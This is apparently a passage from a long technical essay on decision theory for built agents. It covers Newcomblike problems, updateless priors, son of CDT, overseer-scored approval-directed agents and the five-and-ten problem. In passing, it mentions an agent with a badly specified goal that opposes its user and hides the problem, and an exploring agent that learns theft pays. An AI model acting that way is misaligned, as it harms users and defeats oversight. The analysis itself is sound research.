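Wyeth suggests changing the game so that overheating makes the agent take actions it did not intend. This would break another step in the proof, [q] = π*, as radiation does for the robot at the disaster site. A few months earlier, in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) had tried to state the alleged failures of AIXI formally and prove that they occur.

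### Agent Simulates Predictor

In Agent Simulates Predictor, which Gary Drescher proposed in 2010, the agent in Newcomb's problem has much more computing power than the predictor. The agent can simulate the predictor, so it knows whether the opaque box contains $1,000,000 before it chooses. It then treats the contents as fixed. Taking both boxes brings $1,000 more than taking only the opaque box, whether that box is full or empty, so the agent takes both. The predictor cannot simulate the agent, but it can follow this argument, so it leaves the opaque box empty and the agent gets $1,000. A simple program that always takes only the opaque box would have got $1,000,000.

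*Agents that can predict their Newcomb predictor* sets out Vladimir Slepnev's formal version, in which the agent and the predictor both search for proofs. The agent uses Peano arithmetic (PA), a set of axioms about whole numbers, and can search proofs of any length. The predictor uses ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, but searches only proofs up to some length N. ZFC is stronger than PA and can prove that whatever PA proves is true.

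The predictor fills the box if it proves that the agent will take one box. It leaves the box empty if it proves that the agent will take both, or if it proves neither. The agent looks for a proof that one of its actions leads to $1,001,000, then $1,000,000, then $1,000, then $0, and takes the first action for which it finds such a proof. If it finds none, it takes both boxes. The result follows in four steps:

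1. The predictor's search must end, so PA can prove what the predictor does by going through the search step by step.
2. If the predictor fills the box, PA proves that taking both boxes leads to $1,001,000. The agent finds this proof and takes both.
3. If the predictor leaves the box empty, PA proves that taking both leads to $1,000. The agent finds no proof of a higher payoff, so it takes both.
4. ZFC has a short proof of all this. The predictor finds that proof, concludes that the agent will take both boxes and leaves the opaque one empty. The agent gets $1,000.

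The result changes if the two kinds of search are exchanged, so that the agent searches ZFC proofs up to length N and the predictor searches PA proofs of any length. The agent can no longer work out what the predictor will do, but it can prove that the prediction will be correct. It finds a proof that taking one box leads to $1,000,000 and no proof that either action leads to $1,001,000, so it takes one box. The predictor can follow the agent's entire search, and fills the box. This agent gets $999,000 more than the one that could simulate its predictor. *Agent simulates predictor using second level oracles* proves the same two results for agents and predictors with oracles, which are imaginary devices that answer questions no ordinary program can.

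One reader of the first post pointed out that the agent using PA cannot know that the predictor's axioms are consistent, so taking both boxes may be the right choice for it. The reader still worried that the agent can prove that taking one box leads to $0 but not that it leads to $1,000,000.

The two agents in these proofs act differently, so the proofs don't by themselves show that the problem isn't policy-determined. Showing that requires two programs with the same policy but different payoffs. A program could be written to take one box if the result of some enormous calculation is odd. If the result is odd but every proof of this is longer than N, the first predictor finds no proof about what the program will do, so it leaves the box empty.

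| Program | Boxes it takes | What the predictor proves | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| One line: take the opaque box | One | It will take one | $1,000,000 |
| Enormous calculation, then take the opaque box | One | Nothing | $0 |
| One line: take both | Both | It will take both | $1,000 |
| Search for proofs about payoffs | Both | It will take both | $1,000 |

Unlike the agent that simulates its predictor, the program q works out how the predictor would respond to each policy, not what the predictor does when faced with q itself, so q selects the policy of taking one box. If the predictor can follow the search in q, the box is full and q earns as much as the lookup table. If the search is too complicated for the predictor, the box is empty and q gets nothing, $1,000 less than a program that takes both boxes. The V in q doesn't capture this difference, because it assigns a policy the same value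 however the agent computes that policy. One proposed remedy is for the agent to choose its policy early, while the predictor can still follow its reasoning.

An agent sometimes does better by being hard to predict. Suppose there are a million boxes, each containing $1,000,000 except the one that the predictor expects the agent to open. A one-line program that always opens the first box gets nothing, while a program that chooses the first box through a calculation the predictor can't follow will almost certainly get $1,000,000. A creator therefore can't solve the problem just by making every agent simple.

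### When the requirement nearly holds

Suppose the payoff from running a program is never far from the value of its policy, so that |U(p) − V([p])| ≤ ε for every program p. The embedded optimiser q still carries out π*, the policy with the highest value. It follows that

U(q) ≥ V(π*) − ε ≥ V([p]) − ε ≥ U(p) − 2ε

The first inequality holds because q earns at least the value of its policy minus ε. The second holds because no policy has a higher value than π*, and the third because p earns at most the value of its policy plus ε. So no program can beat q by more than 2ε.

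The umbrella example shows that this bound cannot be improved in general. Suppose thinking lowers a program's payoff by between 0 and c. Subtracting c/2 from the value of every policy doesn't change which policy is best, and it puts every program's payoff within c/2 of the value of its policy. With ε = c/2, the bound is c, which is exactly how much lower q's payoff is than the lookup table's.

The bound's usefulness depends on the stakes. In Yudkowsky's version of a problem by the philosopher Derek Parfit, a selfish driver finds a traveller stranded in the desert and will help only if he expects the traveller to pay him $100 afterwards. The driver has to judge this from the traveller's face and voice. Some people may blush more than others because of how they reason, so the problem is not purely decision-determined but what Yudkowsky calls "decision-contaminated".

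Suppose rescue is worth $1,000,000 to the traveller, and that for a given policy, the traveller's way of thinking can change the chance of rescue by at most one percentage point either way. Then ε is about $10,000, and an agent like q falls at most about $20,000 short of the best program. That is small compared with the value of rescue, but it is 200 times the $100 payment to the driver. If paying makes rescue much more likely, the creator can be confident that q will do better than any program that refuses to pay. But another program that pays might still beat q by much more than $100.

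The bound is useless in the Heating Up game. Programs with the same policy get either ten prizes or none, so ε is at least five prizes, and the bound allows q to lose all ten. In Agent Simulates Predictor, ε is at least $500,000.

### Counting time and heat as part of the output

An obvious fix is to count running time and heat as part of what the agent does. A policy would then assign an action, a running time and an amount of heat to each observation. Two programs that give the same answer at different speeds would have different policies, so the equation would hold even with a penalty for running time.

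Yudkowsky's paper offers some support for this. He counts anything an agent controls as a decision. If a seizure sometimes makes the agent do something other than what it decided, he treats the seizure as a chance event that comes between the decision and its effects. By this standard, running time belongs in the policy to the extent that the agent controls it. Wyeth's response to the Heating Up game relies on a similar distinction between computations the agent controls and those it doesn't.

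But an agent like q has only limited control over its running time. In the umbrella example, the best policy in the new sense is to follow the forecast without searching, but by the time q has found this policy, it has already spent time searching. So the repair restores U(p) = V([p]), but the other step in the proof, [q] = π*, now fails. The program q chooses the right action but takes too long, so its payoff is still c lower than the table's.

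Limiting the search to policies that q can carry out repairs the proof but weakens its conclusion. If the search takes ten seconds, q can choose any running time of ten seconds or more, so it can match the best program that takes at least that long but may do worse than a faster one. This is enough if the environment rewards an answer after exactly one minute, because q can finish its search and wait, but not if the answer must come within one second.

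In the heat example, q might compare the available actions with little computation and take one prize without trying to reverse the hash. That is better than none, but the table with the stored answer would still get ten. If the game has no time limit and the thermometer responds only to rapid heating, a program could get all ten by reversing the hash slowly. The creator would need to build in this precaution from the start, because the program would have to slow down before it overheated.

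Counting even the whole source code as part of the output would make every problem policy-determined, since no two different programs would have the same policy. But q could then carry out the best policy only if it were already the best program. The repair is therefore useful only for features of the computation that q can still adjust after finding its policy.

### Action theory, policy theory and agent theory

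In *Action theory is not policy theory is not agent theory*, Wyeth separates three questions that decision theorists often treat as one. Action theory is about which action is best, and it treats the decision-maker as separate from the rest of the world. He places CDT here, along with reinforcement learning, in which an AI system learns from rewards. Policy theory is about which policy is best if the environment may respond to the policy as well as to the actions it produces. Newcomb's problem belongs here, as do FDT and some versions of EDT. Agent theory is about which agent is best to build, including its program and the machine that runs it. Wyeth includes bounded optimality here, which is Stuart Russell's idea of finding the best program for a particular machine.

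Policy substitution belongs to policy theory. The creator's original question, what to build, belongs to agent theory, but the equation U(p) = V([p]) turns it into a question about policies. If the equation doesn't hold, the creator has to compare programs, and the best thing to build might not be an intelligent agent. Wyeth gives the example of a world that is about to flood, where the best thing to build may be a boat.

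Wyeth doubts that the assumptions of policy theory are realistic. He asks of EDT, "why can the environment see the policy but not the program?" The assumption is reasonable when a predictor asks the agent what it would do in various situations, or runs a copy and looks only at the output, because the predictor then learns little beyond the policy. But it could also measure how long the copy takes to run, and a predictor that examines the agent's circuits can learn much more. Wyeth remarks that if the environment only runs simulations, CDT and EDT seem to give the same advice anyway, since a CDT agent that may be in a simulation has a causal reason to take one box.

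He prefers to start from action theory, whose assumptions he expects to be good most of the time in universes like ours, and to correct for its flaws where necessary. He knows of no useful applications of policy theory in industry. He sees no general solution for agent theory, partly because the best agent probably depends on details of its universe.

### Whether fairness is a useful notion

Contributors to LessWrong have long disagreed about whether decision theorists should restrict themselves to fair problems. Those in favour argue that without some restriction, no theory could count as better than another, because for any theory, however ridiculous, someone can invent a problem in which only its followers get paid. On this view, paying an agent because its source code is a prime number isn't a decision problem at all. One contributor would define a problem much as Demski does, as a function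 that doesn't take the agent's code as an input.

Opponents reply that the world does not meet this requirement. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of the obstacles to reasoning well as part of the world one is reasoning about, likewise notes that such agents must optimise an environment that is not of type "function". The world might contain a disguised copy of the agent's code, and no general method can detect every dependence on that code. A person who builds an agent also determines how well it will do in every situation it might meet, fair or unfair. Some opponents therefore think that a decision theory should offer the best trade-offs across the problems that people and AI systems will face.

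The two sides also disagree about which problems are unfair. Agent Simulates Predictor seems fair to some because a simple program that takes one box gets the million, while one that takes both doesn't. They want a theory that succeeds on a class of problems wide enough to include it, though nobody in that debate had defined the class precisely. Others exclude it because the predictor's success depends on how the agent reaches its decision.

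The opponents have the better standard for a creator, who cares about the payoff from running q in the environments it will meet. Calling one of those environments unfair doesn't bring back any money lost there. As Yudkowsky asks, "what is the use of objecting that real life is unfair?" Fairness is still a useful notion to the creator because it identifies the problems in which searching through policies is enough. One defender of the notion similarly argues that it is useful in research, because studying one class of fair problems led to CDT and studying another led to TDT, even if neither class includes everything an agent might face.

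One opponent suggested combining theories that do well on different kinds of problem, so that the agent first works out which kind it faces and then uses the theory that does best on that kind. This could help when a payment or penalty depends on the agent's final answer. It is less promising when the environment responds to the thinking itself, because identifying the problem takes time, produces heat and gives a weak predictor more reasoning to follow.

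## Which beliefs and which decision theory the agent takes from its creator

The creator writes V, so q inherits the creator's prior and way of connecting policies to results. Two creators who want only money can therefore build agents that act differently in the same problem.

### What the creator did not know

In counterfactual mugging, let p be the creator's probability that the coin lands on the winning side, where the predictor pays $10,000 to an agent that would have handed over $100 on the losing side. The policy of paying is worth 10,000p − 100(1 − p), and the policy of refusing is worth nothing. The creator therefore wants the agent to pay only if

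10,000p > 100(1 − p), that is, p > 1/101

| What the creator knows when building the agent | p | Value of paying | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|---|
| The coin is fair | 0.5 | $4,950 | Pays |
| A witness who is right 99% of the time reports the losing side | 0.01 | $1 | Pays |
| A witness who is right 99.9% of the time reports the losing side | 0.001 | −$89.90 | Refuses |
| The coin fell on the losing side | 0 | −$100 | Refuses |

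When the predictor asks for the $100, all four agents know the coin fell on the losing side, but they act differently because their creators knew different things. An agent like q is updateless only about what its creator did not know.

Whether the creator should look at the coin before building depends on what the predictor examines. If it examines the finished agent, looking is worth $50. A creator who sees the winning side builds an agent that would pay, and collects $10,000, while one who sees the losing side builds an agent that refuses, and loses nothing. The average is $5,000, compared with $4,950 for building a paying agent without looking. But the predictor might work out what the creator would have built if the coin had fallen the other way. In that case, a creator who looks and would build a refuser on seeing the losing side gets nothing on either side, and would have done better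 not to look.

### When the stored prior is wrong

In Wyeth's coin-toss example, the designers lost $10 because the agent's prior reflected less than they knew. The same mistake costs $100 in counterfactual mugging, and the opposite mistake is more expensive. If the creator thinks the coin is fair but stores a prior that is certain of the losing side, the agent refuses to pay, and the creator loses $4,950 in expectation. Smaller errors do no harm here if the stored probability of the winning side and the creator's own are both above or both below 1/101.

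*In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* (Demski, 2024) describes a game in which the predictor asks for another $100 every week, always because of the same coin toss. If the coin had landed on the winning side, the predictor would have paid $10,000 in every week in which the agent would have given up the $100. Under the prior, paying has an expected value of $4,950 each week, so an updateless agent pays forever. Demski suspects that many people who would pay at first would feel foolish by the hundredth week, having handed over $10,000 for the sake of a world they know is not real.

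This agent knows how the coin landed. If someone offered it a side bet on the result, it would bet correctly, because the bet affects only the world in which it is offered. It still pays the predictor because the predictor's payments in the other world depend on its answer, and it continues to give that world a weight of one half.

An updateless agent can still learn in the ordinary way. Suppose the predictor tosses the coin afresh each week and forecasts what the agent would do after the same earlier tosses. The creator thinks the coin is equally likely to be fair or to land on the losing side every time. After n losing tosses in a row, the probability that the next toss wins is 1/(2 + 2ⁿ⁺¹). This is 1/66 after five losing tosses and 1/130 after six, so it first falls below 1/101 after the sixth. The best policy is therefore to pay for the first six weeks and refuse after that if every toss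 has lost. If any toss wins, the coin must be fair and the agent should always pay. q uses the earlier tosses exactly as an updating agent would, and ignores only the current one.

Learning can break down if the prior contains strange possibilities. Demski imagines a prior that gives a 50% chance of ending up in Lizard World, where lizards reward agents whose policy is to update on what they see. If the reward is worth more than the $4,950 from a counterfactual mugging, an updateless agent on Earth refuses to pay the predictor. Seeing that it is on Earth doesn't change its choice, because the lizards' reward depends on what it would do on Earth. A 1 in 1,000 chance of Lizard World has the same effect if the reward is about $4.9 million.

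Demski argues that an agent needs a broad prior to learn what world it is in, and that a broad prior is likely to contain many such worlds. Descriptions of decision problems usually hide this difficulty by assuming that the agent's prior matches the problem, without explaining how the agent came to have that prior or why nothing else in it matters.

### Letting the agent revise its prior

Demski considers one remedy in which the agent stays updateless about recent observations but eventually updates on each of them. It uses the beliefs it would have had at some earlier time, and that time keeps moving forward. If the delay is a year, the agent pays 52 times in the weekly game with a single toss, losing $5,200, and then stops.

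This remedy reduces what the agent would have received had it won the toss. The predictor would have made 52 payments, or $520,000, and then stopped as well. Before the toss, each week after the first year was worth another $4,950, and the agent gives all of that up. An agent that foresaw this would have the usual reason to make itself fully updateless. Demski also considers keeping UDT as it is and choosing a prior that limits how much one possible world can depend on what the agent does in another. The creator would then have to explain why this limit holds in reality, since otherwise the prior is false. Demski claims only that a UDT agent can refuse to learn in ways that seem bad, not that rational agents must eventually update.

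Macé, Clifton and Kollin (2023), in *Open-minded updatelessness*, deal with a narrower problem, in which the prior leaves out a possibility because nobody had thought of it. They use the game of Chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and each can swerve or drive on. One driver, a predictor, moves first, and the other, Alice, sees its move before making her own. Alice gets 0 if she drives on and the predictor swerves, −1 if she swerves after the predictor drives on, and −10 if they crash. A normal predictor swerves if it foresees that Alice would drive on regardless, and drives on if it foresees that she would swerve in response. A "crazy" predictor drives on whatever Alice would do.

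Let c be the prior probability that the predictor is crazy. The policy of always driving on is worth −10c. The policy of swerving if the predictor drives on is worth −1, because both kinds of predictor then drive on. Alice should therefore swerve only if c is above 1/10.

Suppose Alice has never thought of crazy predictors, so her policy is always to drive on. She then sees the predictor drive on, and it occurs to her that it might be crazy. A closed-minded agent would keep its policy and crash. An open-minded agent asks what probability it should have given to crazy predictors at the start, and follows the policy that would have been best given that probability. If the probability is 1/2, driving on is worth −5, so Alice swerves.

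This differs from updating on what Alice has seen. If she decides that c should have been 1/20, driving on was worth −0.5 beforehand, which is better than −1, so she drives on. She does this even though she is certain to crash, because a normal predictor would have foreseen her choice and swerved, so the one in front of her must be crazy. An open-minded agent can correct an omission in its prior, but it still follows the policy that is best under the corrected prior, even when it knows that doing so will now lead to a loss.

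An open-minded agent also becomes easier to exploit. A normal predictor that knows Alice is open-minded can deliberately drive on to make her think of crazy predictors and give way. She then gets −1, whereas a closed-minded agent would have got 0. Macé and colleagues consider an agent that revises its policy only when this would not make it exploitable, but in this game that agent crashes into every crazy predictor. They show that no agent can always be both unexploitable and optimal according to its revised prior, and they prefer to accept some exploitation.

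A reader of *Open-minded updatelessness* objected that any way of revoking a commitment gives up value. The reply was that an open-minded agent gives up no expected value, because it judges policies from the start of the game using a prior it now thinks is better. That seems right if the revised prior really is better. But the predictor also decides when Alice thinks of new possibilities, so a creator should worry about who will supply the agent with ideas. Being closed-minded also causes difficulties, because a newly discovered rule may forbid an action that the old policy requires.

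A prior can also change because the agent thinks harder about how to choose one. A comment on *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT*, from the side of those who first proposed open-mindedness, lists this as a reason for change, along with becoming aware of new possibilities. In *Coherent Care*, Demski suggests storing a prior next to the agent's current beliefs and passing both to the decision procedure. The prior could then change along with the concepts the agent uses to describe the world, so a creator would not have to fix it permanently.

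### The creator's own decision theory

A creator judges possible agents from outside the problem, which *Embedded vs. External Decision Problems* calls the external view. Those agents need not use the creator's decision theory. An updateless agent always takes one box in Newcomb's problem, so asking what that same agent would have earned by taking two is odd. The creator can compare it with a different agent that takes both, using causal, evidential or other assumptions about what would follow from building each.

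Suppose the predictor in Newcomb's problem is right 99% of the time and scans the finished agent before filling the opaque box. An agent that takes only the opaque box can expect 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000. An agent that takes both boxes can expect 0.01 × $1,000,000 + $1,000 = $11,000. The creator's choice of agent causes the result of the scan, so even a CDT creator builds a one-boxer.

Now suppose the predictor scanned the creator last week, forecast what kind of agent the creator would build, and filled the box accordingly. A CDT creator gives some probability b to the box already being full and treats b as fixed. A one-boxer is worth $1,000,000b and a two-boxer $1,000,000b + $1,000, so the creator builds a two-boxer. The predictor usually foresees this, so the agent earns $11,000 on average.

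A CDT creator may not know whether the scan behind the prediction has already happened. A one-boxer gets $979,000 more than a two-boxer if the scan is still to come, and $1,000 less if it has already happened. The one-boxer is therefore the better agent to build if the probability that the scan is still to come exceeds 1/980, or about 0.1%. If the agent will be able to find out when the scan took place, the creator does better still by building an agent that takes one box if the scan came after the creator's choice and two if it came before.

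### Son of CDT

Decision theorists often use "son of CDT" to mean the theory that a CDT agent would give its successor or adopt by rewriting itself. According to Soares and Fallenstein, CDT at time t recommends an agent that from then on does what would have been best, judged by the causal effects of choices made at t. Such an agent does well in Newcomblike problems that begin after t, but badly in those that began before.

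The same CDT agent can therefore want different successors at different times. Suppose it will be copied and then play the prisoner's dilemma against its copy. If it can rewrite its code before the copying, it makes itself cooperate, because both copies will inherit the change and each will get 2 instead of 1. If it can't rewrite its code until after the copying, it still defects, even though its preferences are the same.

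Yudkowsky claims that causal and evidential agents would, if they could, choose to imitate his timeless decision theory on a large class of problems. An agent that follows causal decision theory (CDT) would not choose to do so for predictions that have already been made. A CDT creator can accept that an agent that takes one box even in those cases ends up richer. But the creator attributes the extra money to a prediction that building the agent can no longer affect, and so concludes that building a one-boxer would only lose $1,000.

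Soares and Fallenstein argue that ignoring past predictions can harm an agent even after the early predictors have moved on, because anyone with a copy of its original source code can later create a problem that depends on such a prediction. In a variant of their blackmail example, a researcher has that code and can release a virus that will cost both sides $150 million unless the agent pays $100 million. The researcher releases it only if confident that the agent will pay. The agent can rewrite itself after the researcher has obtained the code but before the researcher decides whether to release the virus.

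The agent would do best to make itself refuse to pay, because the researcher would predict this from the original code and leave the agent alone. But a CDT agent treats the researcher's forecast as independent of what it does now. If it expects the researcher to predict payment, it expects the virus to come regardless, and being able to pay will save it $50 million. So it might spend up to almost $50 million to avoid a change that would have protected it. Son of CDT has the same weakness when the forecast is based on code that predates it.

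A CDT creator might still build a one-boxer after an early scan if the predictor made its forecast by simulating the creator, because the creator may then be inside the simulation. Cooper and colleagues study this possibility for Newcomblike problems in general. Suppose the creator thinks there is a 50% chance it is in the simulation and cares about the money the real agent will receive. Building a one-boxer then has a 50% chance of causing the predictor to add $1,000,000, which easily outweighs the $1,000 that a one-boxer gives up. This argument depends on the creator's beliefs about simulations and doesn't apply if the predictor made its forecast in some other way.

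### Evidential and updateless creators

An EDT creator builds a one-boxer after an early scan too. If the creator builds a one-boxer, the predictor probably foresaw it, so the expected payoff is $990,000, compared with $11,000 for a two-boxer. This reasoning fails if the creator has already looked in the box. Once the creator knows the box is full, building a one-boxer is no longer evidence about its contents, and a two-boxer gets $1,000 more.

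| Creator | Predictor will scan the finished agent | Predictor has scanned the creator | Predictor has scanned the creator, who has since seen a full box |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDT | One-boxer | Two-boxer | Two-boxer |
| EDT | One-boxer | One-boxer | Two-boxer |
| UDT | One-boxer | One-boxer | One-boxer |

In the last column, the predictor filled the box if it expected the creator to build a one-boxer even after seeing the money. A UDT creator compares policies for building agents using a prior that includes the possibility of an empty box, so looking inside doesn't change which agent it builds. For the same reason, a UDT creator who has seen the coin land on the losing side in counterfactual mugging may still build an agent that pays, if the predictor's forecast depends on what the creator would have built after seeing that result. The rule that a creator who knows the result builds an agent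 that refuses to pay therefore applies to creators who update.

An EDT creator does not always build an EDT agent, even when no one has yet predicted the agent's behavior. Soares and Fallenstein describe a stock-trading agent that faces a 0.4% chance of a scandal that would cost it $150 million. A researcher who knows whether there is a scandal, and can predict what the agent will do, asks it for $100 million in exactly two cases: there is no scandal and the agent would pay, or there is a scandal and the agent would refuse. An EDT agent asked for the money pays, because paying is evidence that there is no scandal.

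The creator considers the problem before any message arrives. An agent that pays gets the message whenever there is no scandal, so its expected loss is 0.996 × $100 million + 0.004 × $150 million, or $100.2 million. An agent that refuses has an expected loss of only $0.6 million, all from the possible scandal. So if the researcher will examine the finished agent, an EDT creator builds one that refuses. Soares and Fallenstein conclude that EDT is unstable in much the same way as CDT. A UDT creator has no such reason to change theories if the agent has the creator's prior and the problem is policy-determined.

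### What the creator "would have chosen"

The phrase "the policy its creator would have chosen" can mean the policy the creator would actually have picked, the policy that best fits the creator's stated beliefs and goals, or the policy the creator would have picked after more thought. These can differ even in a simple problem such as counterfactual mugging. Suppose the creator says that the coin is fair and that only money matters. Writing out the policy by hand, the creator imagines losing the toss, dislikes paying and enters "refuse". But the agent should pay if it follows the stated beliefs and goals. After more thought, the creator might decide that No-mega, a predictor that rewards refusing, is just as likely as the predictor in the problem, in which case the agent should refuse.

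An agent that reproduces the creator's actual choice needs a model of the creator's psychology, including any hasty judgments. If the model is accurate, the agent does only as well as the policy the creator would have chosen, mistakes included. Such mistakes may be mild. Arbital's *Approval directed agents* considers an agent guided by the approval of an apathetic overseer who evaluates proposed actions only superficially. That agent would do its work carelessly, whereas an agent with a badly specified goal might actively oppose its user and hide the problem.

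The program q uses the creator's stated beliefs and goals, so any error in them carries over into the policy. Dai's original rule comes closer to what the creator would choose after careful thought, because it allows the creator enough time and computing power.

Demski gives a reason for preferring the considered choice. Suppose designers know exactly what humans value but have only narrowed the human prior to two candidates, and only the AI will be able to tell which is correct. Acting on an even mixture of the two could be catastrophic by the standards of the correct one. The designers would therefore want the AI to update on this question, finding out which candidate is correct and using only that one. In counterfactual mugging, suppose one candidate assigns the winning side a probability of one half and the other assigns it zero. The mixture assigns it one quarter, so an agent using the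 mixture pays, while an agent that discovers the second candidate is correct refuses.

Demski thinks the designers are unsure which beliefs they endorse, rather than which beliefs they have. People who accept UDT for themselves are in the same position, since they are still working out which prior to use. But there has to be a limit on what counts as the creator thinking more about this. If it includes everything the creator would learn by watching events unfold, the policy they would choose is the one an updating agent would follow, and the agent refuses to pay once it has seen the coin land on the losing side. The creator can allow better reasons for choosing a prior while excluding the result of the toss. This is harder when the missing knowledge is mathematical, because thinking longer can reveal the answer.

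### An overseer who scores the agent

A creator can also leave the evaluation to an overseer, who scores each action after the agent takes it. In *Approval-directed agency and the decision theory of Newcomb-like problems*, Oesterheld (2019) calls an agent "approval-directed" if it chooses actions to get the highest score. He uses this to model reinforcement learning, with the overseer in the role of the reward function. The agent and the overseer each use a decision theory, the agent to predict its score and the overseer to estimate how much utility the action brought.

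Oesterheld shows that what the overseer observes determines whether the agent's choice follows from its own decision theory or the overseer's. In his first version of Newcomb's problem, the overseer sees how much money the agent received. The score depends only on that amount, so it makes no difference whether the overseer reasons causally or evidentially. A CDT agent takes both boxes and an EDT agent takes one.

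In his second version, the money goes to something the overseer values, but the overseer sees only which boxes the agent took. If the predictor is right 90% of the time, an overseer who uses EDT gives a score of 900,000 for taking one box and 101,000 for taking both. The agent's action directly causes its score, so even a CDT agent takes one box. An overseer who uses CDT assumes that the chance the opaque box is full doesn't depend on the agent's choice, and therefore scores taking both boxes 1,000 higher, so even an EDT agent takes both.

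| What the overseer sees | Overseer's theory | CDT agent | EDT agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| The money | CDT or EDT | Both boxes | One box |
| Only the action | EDT | One box | One box |
| Only the action | CDT | Both boxes | Both boxes |

After seeing the agent take both boxes, an overseer who believes in CDT agrees that the opaque box is probably empty, so the accurate estimate of the agent's winnings is $101,000. But scoring by accurate estimates rewards taking one box, which the overseer considers a mistake. The overseer therefore has to either misstate the expected winnings when scoring the agent or accept an agent that takes one box.

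The proof assumes that the overseer knows everything the agent knows, and that the agent already has a model of the world and makes a single decision. That decision can be the choice of a whole policy, which brings the proof's result close to policy substitution. In q, the function V scores each policy before anything happens, like an overseer who sees only the action. The creator's way of connecting policies to results therefore determines what q does. If the creator instead trains an agent by rewarding observed results, the decision theory implicit in the agent's own learning method also matters.

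Oesterheld therefore concludes that designers who want the overseer's decision theory to prevail must have the overseer give the score before seeing anything new about the world. The scores will then be less accurate, which may slow learning. If the overseer considers both the action and its results, the designers have to get the overseer's and the agent's decision theories right. Oesterheld leaves open which theory, if any, describes existing reinforcement learning algorithms. Bell, Linsefors and colleagues take up part of that question in *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*, which analyses value-based algorithms. These algorithms learn to estimate how much reward each action will bring.

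## Computing the policy inside the agent

The pseudocode for q is short because it leaves out the hard parts. It calls `UTILITY(w, policy)` as if it were easy to substitute any policy for the agent in a model of the world. It loops through `ALL_POLICIES` as if the list were short. It also reads fixed probabilities from `PRIOR`, although the agent can learn things from a long calculation that its creator didn't know.

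### Putting a policy in the agent's place

To compute V(π), q has to work out what would happen if the agent had policy π. But the agent in the model is q itself, which has only one policy and usually not the one it is considering. The direct method is to write the model with a gap wherever the agent's behaviour matters, and to fill every gap with π. Transparent Newcomb with a perfect predictor has two gaps:

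```
def transparent_newcomb(policy):
    full = (policy["full"] == "one box")       # gap 1: the forecast
    seen = "full" if full else "empty"
    action = policy[seen]                      # gap 2: the choice
    return 1_000_000 * full + 1_000 * (action == "both boxes")
```

Missing a gap can reverse the answer. If the creator fills only the second gap and treats the contents of the large box as fixed, taking both boxes yields $1,000 more than taking only the large box, whatever it contains.

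An exact copy of the agent is the easiest occurrence to find, but even a copy may be written in another programming language. The agent can sometimes prove that such a program always gives the same outputs as its own code, though no method works for every pair of programs. A predictor may also contain nothing that resembles the agent's code. For instance, the driver in Parfit's problem only looks at the traveller's face and listens to his voice.

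It isn't clear how far π should take the place of near-copies of the agent. Suppose the agent plays the earlier prisoner's dilemma against a program that makes the same choice as the agent with probability s. If the creator's model includes this link, cooperating is worth 2s and defecting is worth s + 3(1 − s), so cooperating is better when s is above 3/4. If the model treats the other program as unrelated, defecting is always better by 1. *Embedded Agency* describes the idea that an agent has full "logical control" over exact copies and much less over weakly correlated programs, but leaves open how this would work.

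One possible measure of similarity between two agents is the extent to which one short description can cover both their programs (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025, *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*). A prior that favours simple worlds then favours worlds in which agents resemble each other, because such worlds take less information to describe. This gives an ideal reasoner grounds to expect similar agents to act alike, but a creator modelling a particular near-copy still has to estimate s.

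The direct method therefore leaves much of the work to the creator. *Embedded Agency* similarly says that, in decision problems generally, dividing the world into an agent-shaped hole and everything else is "most of the work". q gets this division from its creator, but if q later discovers a predictor the creator left out, it has to find the new hole itself.

### The five-and-ten problem

An agent without such a model might treat its own action as one more fact about the world, and reason from statements such as "if I take the $5, I will get $5". The five-and-ten problem shows how this can go wrong. The agent can take a $5 bill or a $10 bill, and it cares only about money. It knows its own code and the code that determines its payoff.

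```
agent:
    search for proofs, up to some length, of sentences of the form
        "if agent = 5 then payoff = x, and if agent = 10 then payoff = y"
    if a proof turns up with x > y, return 5
    otherwise, return 10

payoff:
    return whatever agent returns
```

One would expect this agent to find no proof in favour of the $5, and so to take the $10. But if it searches for long enough, it takes the $5. Let S be the sentence "if the agent takes the $5 it gets $5, and if it takes the $10 it gets $0". The argument runs as follows:

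1. Suppose there is a proof of S short enough for the agent to find.
2. The agent finds it and takes the $5, because 5 is more than 0.
3. The first half of S is then true, because the agent gets $5. The second half is true too, because the agent doesn't take the $10, and in logic an "if" statement with a false condition counts as true.
4. So if S is provable, S is true. The agent's axioms are strong enough to prove this.
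5. By Löb's theorem, any system of this kind that can prove "if S is provable, then S is true" can also prove S.
6. A proof of S therefore exists, and the agent finds it and takes the $5.

The agent has made no logical error. The statement "if the agent takes the $10, it gets $0" is true, but only because the agent never takes the $10. *Embedded Agency* calls this a spurious proof. Thinking for longer doesn't help the agent, because the proof is valid. An agent that uses probabilities has a related difficulty: if it is certain that it won't take the $10, its expected payoff given that it does is 0/0, which is undefined.

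Two obvious repairs don't fully work. One is to have the agent look at the shortest proofs first. It then takes the $10 here, because the true payoffs are easy to prove. But if the payoff comes from a more complicated program that does the same thing, the spurious proof can be shorter, since it doesn't require working through the program. The other repair is to leave the agent slightly unsure of what it will do. Suppose an agent nearly always turns left, and would turn right only if a cosmic ray had damaged its circuits. It expects turning right to go badly because a damaged agent does many other things badly, so it keeps turning left for a bad reason.

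The agent could also explore, which means occasionally taking random actions to see what happens. This gives it real evidence, but only about actions nobody could foresee. *Embedded Agency* gives the example of an applicant for a security guard job whose interviewer can read its source code. A rare random theft might not stop the interviewer from hiring it, so the applicant could learn that stealing pays, even though it would never get the job if stealing were its normal policy.

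The program q avoids the five-and-ten problem because it never derives consequences from the statement "q takes the $10". It puts 5 and then 10 in the agent's place in the payoff program, computes payoffs of $5 and $10, and takes the $10. It can do this because the creator has marked the agent's place. An agent that had to find that place by proving things about its own behaviour could run into spurious proofs again.

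### Agents that predict themselves

Filling the gaps is harder when the model contains another agent that is reasoning about q. If each agent runs the other's program to see what it will do, neither run ever ends. No ordinary program can predict all others correctly either, because someone could write a program that runs the predictor on its own code and then does the opposite of the prediction.

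In *Reflective Oracles* (2015), Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano get around this with an oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions about programs, including programs that consult the oracle. A program can query the oracle about whether another program will output 1 with probability greater than p. The oracle answers yes if the probability is above p and no if it is below. If the probability is exactly p, the oracle may answer at random.

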